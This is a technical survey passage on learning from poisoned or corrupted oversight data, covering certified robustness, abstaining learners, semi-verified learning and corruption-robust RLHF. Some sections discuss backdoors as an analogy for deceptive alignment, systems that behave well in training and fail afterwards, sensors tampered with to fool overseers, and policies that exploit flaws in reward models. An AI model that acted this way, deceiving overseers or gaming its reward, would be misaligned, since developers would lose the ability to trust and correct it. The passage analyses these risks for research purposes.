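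Pretrained language models suit this method well because they can learn a new task from few examples. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each part. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples (0.5% of the data) to make the combined system call a different tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. It took 150 seconds to answer on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model, though running the copies in parallel would remove most of the delay.

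The results were weaker for preference data, where Ghitu and Wicker used only 20 parts. With plain voting, they could certify an average of only about the first six tokens (words or pieces of words) of a response against one changed example. Against nine changed examples, the average was half a token or less. The certificates also cover only the fine-tuning data. All the copies start from the same pretrained model, so bad pretraining data could affect every vote.

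Splitting the data leaves each model with fewer examples of rare cases. If 10,000 requests include ten dangerous ones and the company splits them into 1,000 parts, at least 990 models get no dangerous requests in their training data. Those models may all vote to allow a dangerous request, and that wrong answer would have a certificate of nearly 500. A certificate shows that the bad data didn't change the answer, but the answer can still be wrong.

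### Learners that abstain

In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) certify correctness instead of stability. They point out that a classifier that ignores its data and always answers "incorrect" is perfectly stable. Their learner gives an answer and a corruption rate, and the answer is guaranteed to be right if the true rule belongs to the class and the actual corruption doesn't exceed that rate. The learner abstains when it can't give this guarantee.

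The learner considers every rule in the class that disagrees with at most ηn of the labels. The true rule must be among them, since it disagrees only with labels that the adversary changed. If all these rules give the same answer to a question, that answer is right. If they don't, the learner abstains.

A developer can find the certified rate by running ERM twice for each question. Each run forces the rule to give one of the two answers, "correct" or "incorrect", by adding many copies of the question with that label. Suppose that, on 10,000 labels, the best rule that accepts a piece of code makes 80 mistakes, and the best rule that rejects it makes 350. If the code were unacceptable, the adversary would have had to change at least 350 examples. The answer "correct" is therefore safe against up to 349 changes.

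Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner with the same guarantee can answer more questions than this one. How often it abstains depends on the class and the distribution. For linear classifiers with d features, on data uniform over a ball, it abstains on at most a fraction π√d(2η + ε) of questions, where η is the fraction of the data that is corrupted and ε shrinks as the data grow. With d = 9, η = 1% and ε = 0.1%, it answers more than 80% of questions. With d = 100, η = 0.1% and plenty of data, it answers at least about 94%.

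Within the stated limits, an adversary can't make this learner give a wrong answer, but can make it abstain on a chosen question. Abstaining is often acceptable in oversight, because the developer can send the question to more careful reviewers. It is less acceptable if the system has to act immediately or if the reviewers share the mistake that caused the problem.

When the class of rules is very flexible, the learner almost always abstains. Blum and Saless (2024) note in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* that it must abstain whenever two rules fit all the data but give different answers to the question. Such pairs are easy to find for a large neural network, which can usually fit its training data in many ways.

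Blum and Saless deal with this by assuming that the true rule is simple. Suppose code has a single quality score, and a rule's complexity is the number of times its verdict switches as the score rises. Among the rules that fit all but a given number of the labels, the simplest one that rejects a piece of code might have one switch, and the simplest one that accepts it might have five. The learner can then reject the code, and that verdict is guaranteed to be correct if the true rule has fewer than five switches. For a neural network that judges code or safety research, nobody knows a measure of complexity by which the true rule is certain to be simple. Correct standards may contain many exceptions, and a rule that ignores them would look simpler than the true rule.

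### Detecting a hidden exception

The VC dimension also limits the search for a rare failure in a finished model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a *backdoor*, a change that makes a model behave differently on a secret input called the trigger. The attacker alters the model itself, so the backdoor need not come from bad training data.

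The attacker chooses a distribution and a normal model. A trigger is then drawn at random from the distribution, and the attacker builds an altered model that differs from the normal one on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction β of all questions. A defender receives either the normal model with a random question or the altered model with its trigger, and has to tell which. With unlimited computing power, the defender can be almost certain only if β is much smaller than 1/d, which for d = 100 means far less than 1% of questions.

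The defence resembles splitting and voting. The defender asks the suspect model to label many small samples of random questions and trains a new model on each. The samples must be small enough that most contain no question on which the suspect model has been altered, but large enough to learn from. If most of the new models disagree with the suspect model on the question at hand, the defender raises an alarm. When β is close to 1/d, no sample size meets both requirements.

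Detection is harder when the defender has limited computing power. A fast algorithm can detect backdoors in any class of models that a fast algorithm can learn. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defender can do much better than guessing for the class of all reasonably small circuits, because an attacker can scramble a circuit so that its inner workings don't reveal the backdoor.

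Christiano and colleagues treat backdoors as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system behaves well when it recognises signs of training and badly when those signs are missing. They note that the analogy is flawed because their attacker must be able to insert a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger, while the inputs on which a deceptive system misbehaves need not be random. Defences that retrain on the model's own answers may also fail, since similar training produced the deception. They think methods that examine how a model computes its answer are more promising, but they have few examples.

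### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether a low average error is good enough depends on how much harm a single decision can do. In the post *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We then care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. A situation is low-stakes only if, among other things, AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

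Retraining makes this setting easier because developers can train on the decisions that come up instead of having to foresee every difficult one. A new kind of question may cause mistakes for a while, but the system adapts before the losses become large. Christiano aims to keep the total loss, relative to a well-behaved system, to order ρk√T. Here ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, k is the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. With k = 1,000 and T = 10 billion, the average loss is about 1% of ρ per decision, and it falls as T grows.

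This bound assumes a perfect training objective, and the proof needs a mathematical property that neural networks lack, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them. If a fixed fraction η of the labels is false, the average loss can stay at order ηρ however long the system runs. A company that recommends films can probably tolerate that loss. But Christiano warns that a low-stakes world can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand, and systematic errors by overseers could push all of those changes in the same direction.

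In a high-stakes setting, ρ may be as large as everything the developer wants to protect, which makes a bound on average loss useless. Removing the false labels would not be enough either. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a 2022 podcast interview, Ziegler explains that a system with a perfect training signal could still behave well throughout training and fail later. It might fail only after seeing clear evidence that training is over, or fail at random so rarely that training is unlikely to catch it. A system that fails once in a million decisions has only about a 10% chance of failing during 100,000 training examples, but would fail about 100 times in 100 million uses.

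Ordinary testing can't easily rule out such failures. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in ten million decisions, a developer needs about 30 million tests without a failure, and labels reliable enough to reveal a failure if one occurs. Ziegler's team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, instead searched for failures deliberately. They trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone is injured, then trained it further on examples that people had written to fool it. This made the classifier somewhat harder to fool with similar attacks, but didn't measurably improve its reliability on ordinary text. Ziegler called the results a little disappointing.

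The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to analyse the algorithms inside a model to estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until that estimate is acceptably small. ARC wants these estimates to be at least as accurate as random sampling, but the plan relies on tools it has not fully developed.

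## What if most labels are bad but a few are known to be good?

The methods so far need most of the data to be good, but on hard questions most labels may be bad. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) cites a survey in which more than 60% of people confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (It is Harrisburg.) A majority vote makes such labels worse. A learner can still sometimes narrow the truth to a few candidates, and a small number of checked labels can then show which one is right.

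### Several truths that look equally good

Let α be the fraction of the data that is good, so α = 1 − η. When half the data are bad, a learner may be unable to tell which half is good, and the problem gets worse as α falls. Suppose only 20 of a company's 100 reviewers apply the right standard (α = 0.2). The other 80 can form four groups of 20, each applying a different wrong standard just as consistently. If the company picks one of the five groups at random, it will be wrong 80% of the time, and no other rule can guarantee a lower error rate.

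Charikar and colleagues asked whether such symmetries are the only real obstacle. They proposed two ways around them:

- A *list-decodable* learner returns at most m answers and guarantees that at least one is within a stated error of the truth.
- A *semi-verified* learner also receives k checked examples, which certainly come from the clean distribution, and returns a single answer.

A learner that outputs a list of candidates can be converted into one that uses a few checked examples, and vice versa. Choosing from a list of m candidates takes on the order of log m checked examples. A learner that needs k checked examples can instead be run on k untrusted ones drawn at random, and repeating this with new draws produces a list. With α = 0.2 and k = 3, all three examples are good with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, so 500 random triples almost certainly include one that is all good. Running the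 learner on every triple then gives a list that contains a right answer. For general k, the list has on the order of (1/α)ᵏ candidates.

### Bad data must blend in or stand apart

Charikar and colleagues' intuition is that bad data can shift the answer only a little if they resemble the good data, and that bad data that differ a lot form a separate cluster, which the learner can list as another candidate.

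Estimating a mean shows how this works. Suppose the good points have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, and again α = 0.2. Call a group of points plausible if it contains 20% of the data and has a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. With enough data, the good points form one such group. The learner proceeds as follows:

1. It picks plausible groups one at a time. Each new group must share less than 2% of the data with every group already picked. The learner stops when no such group is left.
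2. It can't pick ten. Ten groups of 20% add up to 200%, and their 45 pairwise overlaps account for less than 90%, so together they would cover more than 110% of the data.
3. The list therefore has at most nine groups. Either the good group is one of them, or it shares at least a tenth of its points with one of them.
4. In data with standard deviation σ, the mean of any tenth of the points is at most 3σ from the mean of them all. The good group and the listed group are therefore each centred within 3σ of their shared points, so their means are at most 6σ apart.

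For any α, the same argument gives a list of about 2/α means, one of which has an error of order σ/√α. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) gives a similar argument and proves that this rate is the best possible. If the good points are Gaussian, the best rate improves to σ√ln(1/α). At α = 0.2, the two rates are 2.2σ and 1.3σ, ignoring constants.

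The algorithm of Charikar and colleagues avoids searching through all possible groups, which would take far too long. It gives each data point its own estimate of the mean and keeps all the estimates inside a small ellipse. Bad points can affect the good points' estimates only by changing the shape of the ellipse. If they change it much, the algorithm detects them as outliers and removes them. It then clusters the estimates and returns one candidate per cluster, on the order of 1/α in total. The best candidate has an error of order σ/√α, up to a logarithmic factor.

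Checked examples are much more useful with such a list than alone. In data with 10,000 coordinates, even good points lie about 100σ from the true mean, so a learner without a list would have to average about 280 checked points to get within 6σ of it. With a list, the learner can choose between two candidates by looking only at where the checked points fall along the line that joins them. In that direction, each checked point is usually within 2σ of the true mean, so a handful is enough to rule out any candidate far from that mean.

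### Longer lists with smaller errors

An error of several σ is large, and for years nobody knew whether a longer list could reduce it without growing with the number of coordinates. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, proved that it can when the good data are Gaussian with a known standard deviation of σ in every direction. To get one candidate within tσ of the truth, the list needs about

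L = exp(ln²(1/α)/t²)

candidates, up to a constant in the exponent, and no method can do with substantially fewer. Choosing from the list takes on the order of ln L/t² checked points. The table sets all constants to 1, so it shows only rough sizes for α = 0.2 and 10,000 coordinates:

| Error wanted | Candidates on the list | Checked points needed with the list | Checked points needed without untrusted data |
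|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 13 | 3 | 10,000 |
| 0.5σ | 30,000 | 40 | 40,000 |
| 0.1σ | 10¹¹² | 26,000 | 1,000,000 |

Even a huge list needs few checks, because the number of checks grows with the logarithm of the list's length. A dataset that is 80% bad can therefore replace most of the checked data. But the algorithm needs at least about 10,000 to the power ln L untrusted points, which is roughly 10⁴¹ for an error of 0.5σ. The result shows what information the data contain, but nobody could run the algorithm on that many points.

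### Why single marks are not enough

Overseers mostly supply labels, and labels are harder to learn from than points. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* (2021) studies fitting a linear rule to numerical labels when a fraction α of the labels are good and those have random noise of size σ. Even with Gaussian questions, no reasonably short list of candidate rules can guarantee an error below order σ/α, up to logarithmic factors. At α = 1%, this is on the order of 100σ, compared with about 2σ for estimating a Gaussian mean.

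An adversary who controls 5% of the "correct" or "incorrect" marks can split them evenly on only a tenth of the code, but one who controls most of them can do so on all of it. The marks then look random whatever the truth is, so they carry no information and no short list of candidate answers can help. Charikar and colleagues call their own general bound "essentially vacuous" for linear classifiers.

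The company can recover some information by recording who gave each mark. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) studies raters who each mark r random items. If the good raters never err, their share, α, must exceed 1/2ʳ for the marks to reveal anything. At α = 0.2, two items per rater are too few, because the bad raters can make all four possible pairs of marks equally common. Three items are enough, because the true pattern of marks comes from at least 20% of the raters, and at most five of the eight possible patterns can be that common. The marks therefore rule out at least three patterns for every set of three items.

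Together these exclusions leave only a limited number of substantially different possibilities, however many items there are. Ignoring constants, about 100 checked items are enough to infer 90% of the marks correctly. With ten items per rater, the method works even if only slightly more than 1 in 1,024 raters are good. But it needs many raters for every possible set of r items, which is more than a billion raters for 1,000 items and r = 3.

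### Finding the reliable raters

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, need far fewer raters, but each of them has to do more work. The company wants to find the best fraction β of its items, which have quality scores between 0 and 1. The unreliable raters may collude and may know exactly how the reliable ones behave. The guarantee rests on two assumptions about the reliable raters:

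- They make independent errors.
- If the company thinks one item is much better than another, each reliable rater's scores tend to agree. Some raters may be harsher than others.

Since the reliable raters agree about which items are better, they form a cluster that contains a fraction α of the crowd. At most 1/α separate clusters of that size can exist, which is five at α = 0.2. The company rates some random items itself and keeps the cluster that agrees with it best. Without its own ratings, it couldn't tell the reliable raters from a group that copies their behaviour but shuffles the items. The company rates last, so the other raters can't adapt to its ratings.

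Two raters rarely score the same item, so the algorithm can't compare them directly. Instead, it looks for a complete table of ratings that fits the known scores and where the raters fall into a few types. Each rater must supply about 1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings and the company about ln(1/(αβε))/(βε²), where ε is the loss of average quality the company will accept. At α = 0.2, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, that is 2.5 million ratings from each rater and about 900 from the company, ignoring constants.

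Neither number grows with the size of the dataset, but nobody will rate 2.5 million answers. Steinhardt and colleagues think 2.5 million is probably not optimal, and a formula they hope might be achievable gives about 800. The company's own share is already close to the minimum.

Zeng and Shen use checked labels to remove bad raters while training a classifier. In a simplified case, the 20 good raters out of 100 never err and everyone marks every question. If more than 80 raters agree, at least one of them is good, so their answer is right. If no more than 80 agree, the company checks the question and removes everyone who was wrong. At least 20 raters are on each side, so every check removes at least 20 bad raters, and none are left after at most four checks.

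The company can then make the classifier's error as small as it likes, for any clean distribution, even though 80% of the raters were adversarial. In the full method, only a sample of the raters marks each question.

Good raters may make some mistakes, but then each check removes a few good raters along with the bad ones. To make sure that the share of good raters still grows, Zeng and Shen assume that a good rater's chance of error is below α/16 on every question, which is 1.25% when α = 0.2. This assumption fails if good raters usually get even one kind of question wrong.

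### What a few trusted labels add in practice

When cheap labels are mostly right, as they often are, a developer has to decide how to divide its budget between cheap and careful ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested this by training a language model with 8 billion parameters to answer yes-or-no questions. They trained it first on labels from a much smaller model, at a notional price of $0.10 each, and then on true labels, at a notional $1 each.

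| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of cheap labels in the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

A mixture of cheap and true labels was best only for medium-sized budgets. The cheap labels helped the model identify the task, but after enough of them, additional money was better spent on true labels.

There is a strict limit on how much cheap labels can help with measuring a model, as opposed to training it. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) considers a developer who wants to know how often a model is right. An AI judge marks a very large number of answers, and experts mark a few of the same answers to estimate and subtract the judge's bias. If the correlation between the two sets of marks is ρ, using the judge reduces the number of expert marks needed by at most a fraction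 ρ². Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. In that case, a developer who would need 1,000 expert marks without the judge still needs at least 500 with it.

This is a much smaller saving than semi-verified learning can offer. In the mean-estimation example, the untrusted data save so many checks because they narrow down thousands of coordinates at once, but a model's accuracy is a single number.

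Trusted labels can also reveal an error that every cheap label shares. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, examine AI judges that compare pairs of answers and may favour elaborate ones. In the usual statistical model, the judge's preference between answers a and b depends on

(θₐ − θ_b) + c(xₐ − x_b),

where θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, and c is the judge's bias. Adding any amount to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting the same amount from c leaves all the predictions unchanged. The comparisons therefore fit "the judge likes elaboration" and "elaborate answers are better" equally well, no matter how many there are.

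A correction for the bias must assume one of these explanations. On a test where elaboration had nothing to do with quality, correcting one small judge raised the share of the five best answers it identified from 50% to 82%. The same kind of correction made results worse on two other benchmarks. Xu and colleagues therefore apply it only if it improves agreement with a few trusted labels. With ten or more trusted labels, they never applied it wrongly in 6,000 decisions. If the developer can rewrite the answers, it can also show the judge terse and elaborate versions of the same content. These are equally good, so any preference between them must be bias.

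### Where could the checked examples come from?

The checked examples must be a fair sample of the clean distribution, with true labels. Suppose the overseers misjudge 5% of questions, all of one recognisable kind, and a list of candidate rules includes one that gives the true answer and one that gives the answer the overseers believe. A random sample of 60 questions has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the misjudged kind. That question would distinguish the two rules if somebody knew its true answer.

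Overseers who do the checking themselves will repeat their mistake and choose the rule that matches it. If they leave out the questions they find too hard, the two rules fit the checked examples equally well.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an extreme version of this problem. An AI system predicts what cameras will show, and some of the plans it considers involve tampering with the cameras. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions, compares a world in which a diamond is safe with one in which somebody has stolen it and hacked the camera to show the same footage. A system that reports what a human would conclude from the footage gives the same answer in both worlds, while a truthful system gives different answers. Labels based on the footage therefore can't favour the truthful system, however carefully people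 check them.

A developer could plant flaws in code, so that it knows the right label without judging the code, but the planted examples would leave out flaws that nobody thinks to look for. The developer could also wait to see whether the code fails in use, but this takes time and is unacceptable when failure would be catastrophic. Semi-verified learning can work with only a few expert labels, which helps when experts can judge the hard questions but charge a lot. If nobody can judge those questions, the developer has no checked examples of the kind that the theorems require.

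## What happens when corrupted preferences train a reward that a policy then maximises?

The bounds for classifiers limit error on the distribution that the training questions came from. But developers often use the trained classifier as a reward for a second model to maximise. The second model learns to write whatever scores highly, which may include the answers that the classifier misjudges. A classifier that is wrong about 1% of ordinary answers can therefore produce a second model that is wrong nearly every time.

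### From preferences to a policy

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), overseers usually pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. The two answers and the verdict form a *preference pair*. The developer trains a reward model on these pairs, then trains the language model, now called the *policy*, to write answers that the reward model scores highly (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*).

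Reward models normally rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance that an overseer prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

Pr[A preferred to B] = 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

When two options have equal scores, an overseer has a 50% chance of choosing either one. A lead of 1 raises the chance of choosing the higher-scoring option to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the overseers' actual choices as probable as possible.

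When training the policy, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score to keep the policy close to the starting model. The penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. Its average over the policy's answers is β times the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

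Corrupted labels do harm when the developer fits the reward model to them. Suppose a company has 10,000 pairs of programs, and 1% of the programs contain a security hole. About 200 pairs, or 2% of the data, then compare a program that has the hole with one that doesn't. At η = 2%, an adversary can therefore make the program with the hole win every time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting score advantage for having the hole is then infinite, because a larger advantage always makes 200 unanimous wins more probable. Training stops at a finite advantage, but the hole may still add more to a program's score than any real merit does. But the reward model can rank the other 98% of pairs correctly, so it would be very accurate on a test of ordinary pairs.

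### How selection magnifies a small error

The simplest way to maximise a reward is *best-of-N* selection, where the model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 1% of the model's answers have the hole and the reward model scores these above all others. Best-of-N then returns a flawed answer whenever at least one of the N has the hole, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N:

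| Answers to choose from (N) | Chance that the chosen answer is flawed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove a general result about how errors in a reward model affect best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let m be the mean squared difference between the reward model's scores and the true ones, averaged over the starting model's answers. Errors in the scores can reduce the true reward that best-of-N achieves by an amount of order √(Nm), and on some problems they do.

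Choosing from N answers can make any particular answer at most N times as likely as before, so a fixed amount of error does the most harm when it falls on about one answer in N. If scores run from 0 to 1 and m is 0.0001, the typical error is only 0.01, but if all of the error falls on one answer in 500, those answers are each overrated by 0.22. If that puts them at the top, best-of-500 picks one of them 63% of the time.

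A larger N also makes it more likely that a very good answer is among the candidates, so quality tends to rise at first and then fall. Huang and colleagues observed this on school maths problems. A developer can't easily tell where the decline starts, because the reward model's scores keep rising.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect without generating a list of candidates. With the KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose flawed answers score 1 and all others 0.5. If the starting model writes flawed answers 1% of the time, the ideal policy writes them 2.7% of the time at β = 0.5, 60% at β = 0.1 and 99.6% at β = 0.05. A weaker penalty gives the policy more freedom both to improve and to exploit the error in the reward.

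*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) calls the eventual decline in true quality *overoptimization* and studies it under reinforcement learning and best-of-N. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, reinforcement learning tended to produce less improvement and less decline than best-of-N.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is optimal for best-of-N, but can do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, while reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between scores. If the scores are nearly equal, the policy has little to learn from, even when the ranking is perfect. A reward model's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how good the final policy will be.

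### Coverage and pessimism

The harm a reward error can do depends on how far the policy has to move from the answers on which the reward model was accurate. Theorists call the overlap between the policy's answers and those answers *coverage*. Huang and colleagues measure it by comparing the starting model with a target policy that the developer would like to match. For each answer the target policy writes, they divide its probability under the target policy by its probability under the starting model, then average these ratios to get w. If the target policy writes only the best 1% of the starting model's answers, each is 100 times as likely as before, so w = 100.

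Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a loss below ¼√(wm) relative to the target policy. If the reward model swaps scores of 0 and 1 on a fraction η of the starting model's answers, then m = η and the limit becomes ¼√(wη). At w = 100 and η = 1%, the limit is a quarter of the whole scale.

Huang and colleagues also give a method that reaches this limit, apart from a constant factor. It finds a cutoff, discards answers that score below it, and makes each remaining answer more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. Under the KL penalty, an answer's probability can grow exponentially with its score. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, some answers can become about 22,000 times as likely under that penalty, but only about ten times as likely under the new method. In the maths experiments, the new method's accuracy didn't fall as N grew. They call the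 principle *pessimism* because the policy avoids relying on high scores for answers that the starting model rarely writes.

This analysis takes the reward model's error as given. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, start from the corrupted pairs. They assume what is essentially nasty noise on a fraction η of the pairs. Their general method has three parts:

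1. Fit a reward to the pairs, drop the fraction η that fits worst, and refit. Repeat until the fit stops improving.
2. Collect all the rewards that explain the data almost as well as this one. With enough allowance for corruption, this *confidence set* contains the true reward with high probability.
3. Choose the policy that does best, compared with a reference policy, under the least favourable reward in the set.

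The security hole shows why the last two parts are needed. The 200 false pairs agree with each other, so dropping the pairs that fit worst may not remove any of them. But a reward that penalises the hole contradicts only 2% of the pairs, so it also belongs in the confidence set. A pessimistic policy has to do well under that reward too, so it avoids the hole. It also avoids good but unusual programs if only a few pairs support them.

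In this theory, each answer has a list of p numerical *features*, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Coverage then concerns directions in the space of features. Mandal and colleagues prove a different bound for each of three assumptions. The table shows only how the bounds depend on η:

| Coverage assumption | What the data must contain | Loss grows as | At η = 1% | At η = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
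| Uniform coverage | Pairs that differ substantially in every direction | about η | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low relative condition number | Variation in every direction in which the target policy's answers vary, up to a constant factor | η^(1/4) | 32% | 10% |
| Bounded generalised coverage ratio, as well as the previous condition | Enough variation in the direction of the target policy's average features | √η | 10% | 1% |

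Uniform coverage gives the best rate because it rules out the attack on the security hole. The proof requires coverage of at least 5η in every direction, so an adversary can't corrupt all the pairs that bear on one feature. The other two assumptions only require data relevant to the target policy, which is more realistic. Part of the difference between their rates comes from the algorithms. For the second row, the planning subroutine returns only a policy's value, while for the third it also returns how that value would change with the reward.

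The table leaves out large factors. The full bound in the third row is of order νκ√η H²p^(3/2), where H is the number of steps in a task, p is the number of features, and ν and κ are constants that describe the coverage and the preference model. Even with one step, 100 features and both constants set to 1, the bound is about 1,000√η. Rewards in the model lie between −10 and 10, so the bound is informative only if η is below 0.04%.

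*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to several agents, each with its own preferences. The aim is a *Nash equilibrium*, where no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The error is the total amount that the agents could still gain through such changes. It is of order √η if the data cover an equilibrium and every change that a single agent could make to it, and falls to about η under uniform coverage. Computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, so the paper also gives a faster algorithm for a weaker kind of equilibrium, again with an error of order √η.

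### A loss that more data do not remove

These results are for a fixed dataset. A developer can also keep collecting labels while the policy learns. This solves part of the coverage problem, because the new labels are for answers the policy now gives. The usual measure of success is then *regret*, the total amount by which the policies used so far have fallen short of the best one.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that attempts a task K times. After each attempt, an overseer compares it with a fixed reference attempt. An adversary sees the overseer's honest label and can flip it, up to a total of C flips.

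A false label does the most harm when it concerns a kind of attempt that the learner has rarely seen compared. The algorithm therefore gives such comparisons less weight, and sets each weight before the label arrives. It then plans with the most favourable reward that is still plausible. This optimism makes the learner try uncertain options, so that new labels can resolve the uncertainty. Pessimism suits a fixed dataset better, because no new labels will arrive.

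For ordinary average performance, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

p√K/κ + pC/κ,

where κ is now a lower limit on how strongly preferences respond to a difference in reward. If the adversary can flip a fixed fraction of the labels, then C = ηK. Dividing the bound by K gives the loss per episode:

p/(κ√K) + pη/κ.

The first term shrinks as the number of episodes, K, grows, but the second doesn't depend on K. With ten features, κ = 0.2 and η = 1%, the first term is 0.05 after a million episodes and 0.005 after 100 million, while the second stays at 0.5. Rewards run from −1 to 1, so the largest possible loss is 2 per episode, and the bound is uninformative at η = 4%.

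Ni and Lai focus mainly on the worst episodes. If the developer cares about average performance in the worst fraction α of episodes, the corruption term becomes pη/(κα). For the worst 1%, this term is 100 times as large as it is for the average over all episodes, so a corruption rate that is tolerable on average may leave no useful protection against rare disasters.

In simulations with 6,000 episodes and 20 flipped labels, the method's total regret was about half that of a version without the weights. A learner that ignored corruption sometimes had even lower regret, because it explored less. But with 80 flips, its confidence set excluded the true reward in every trial, so it had good results without a valid guarantee.

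A better algorithm can't remove the constant loss. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting in which M overseers judge each episode. Each overseer's chance of preferring an attempt may differ from the ideal one, as long as the differences add up to at most ω over all K episodes. The regret of any algorithm can be as large as order √(K/M) or ω, whichever is greater. Adding overseers reduces √(K/M) but doesn't change ω.

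Suppose one of two policies beats the reference 51% of the time and the other 50%, but the learner doesn't know which is which. Overseers who are off by one percentage point can make both appear to win 50% of the time. The labels then don't show which policy is better, so in one of the two cases the learner uses the worse policy at least half the time. Its average win rate in that case is at least half a percentage point below the better policy's, however many episodes and overseers there are.

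Treating the labels as honest can make regret far larger than it has to be. Shi and colleagues construct a case where a standard optimistic learner that does this has regret of order ω√K, up to the maximum of K. With K = 10,000 and ω = 100, a 1% deviation per episode, the unavoidable regret is of order 100, but this learner's can be of order 10,000.

### What language models do not satisfy

The corruption-robust bounds of Mandal, Nika, Ni and their colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A reward model for language instead learns its features from the data, so corrupted pairs can change the features as well as the weights. Nika and colleagues say they assume linear rewards partly because they know of no method for fitting more general rewards robustly to corrupted preferences. Mandal and colleagues tested their approach only in preliminary simulations of a simple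 grid world and leave language models to future work.

Shi and colleagues also treat more general rewards, but their algorithm relies on optimisation steps that nobody can carry out exactly for a large network. Ni and Lai likewise assume exact planning, and their algorithm needs an upper limit on C in advance.

Coverage is harder to assess. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that language models cover good answers fairly well on standard tasks. If a model already solves a problem once in 100 tries, a policy that always solves it can have w = 100. But developers also use reinforcement learning to teach models things they almost never do at first. If the starting model succeeds once in a billion tries, w is a billion. Then √(wm) is below 0.1 only if m is below 10⁻¹¹, and no realistic set of human preferences makes a reward model that accurate.

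Uniform coverage is even less plausible, because it requires the pairs to test every feature that could affect the reward, including features that no answer has shown yet.

### Will policies exploit their graders?

Many alignment proposals train a main system with the help of a second one, such as a reward model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that the main system is likely to exploit any flaws in the second system because training rewards it for doing so. According to the post, no machine learning system for a non-trivial task was known to have withstood a well-resourced attack. Even KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, lost 97% of its games against an adversary trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

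One reply is that a reward model only has to be right about the answers that the current policy gives. When the policy finds an exploit, the exploit appears in the next batch of answers, overseers mark it down, and the next reward model no longer rewards it. On this view, a fragile reward model mainly means that the developer needs more labels, and larger models have tended to learn from fewer.

In its post, FAR.AI accepts that fresh human feedback helps, but warns that the policy may find exploits faster than people can correct them. The number of corrections needed also depends on how well they generalise. If one corrected example removes a whole class of exploits, a modest number of labels may be enough. If almost every exploit needs its own correction, the number could be unmanageable, especially when a developer trains a system for a long time on a skill that the starting model lacks.

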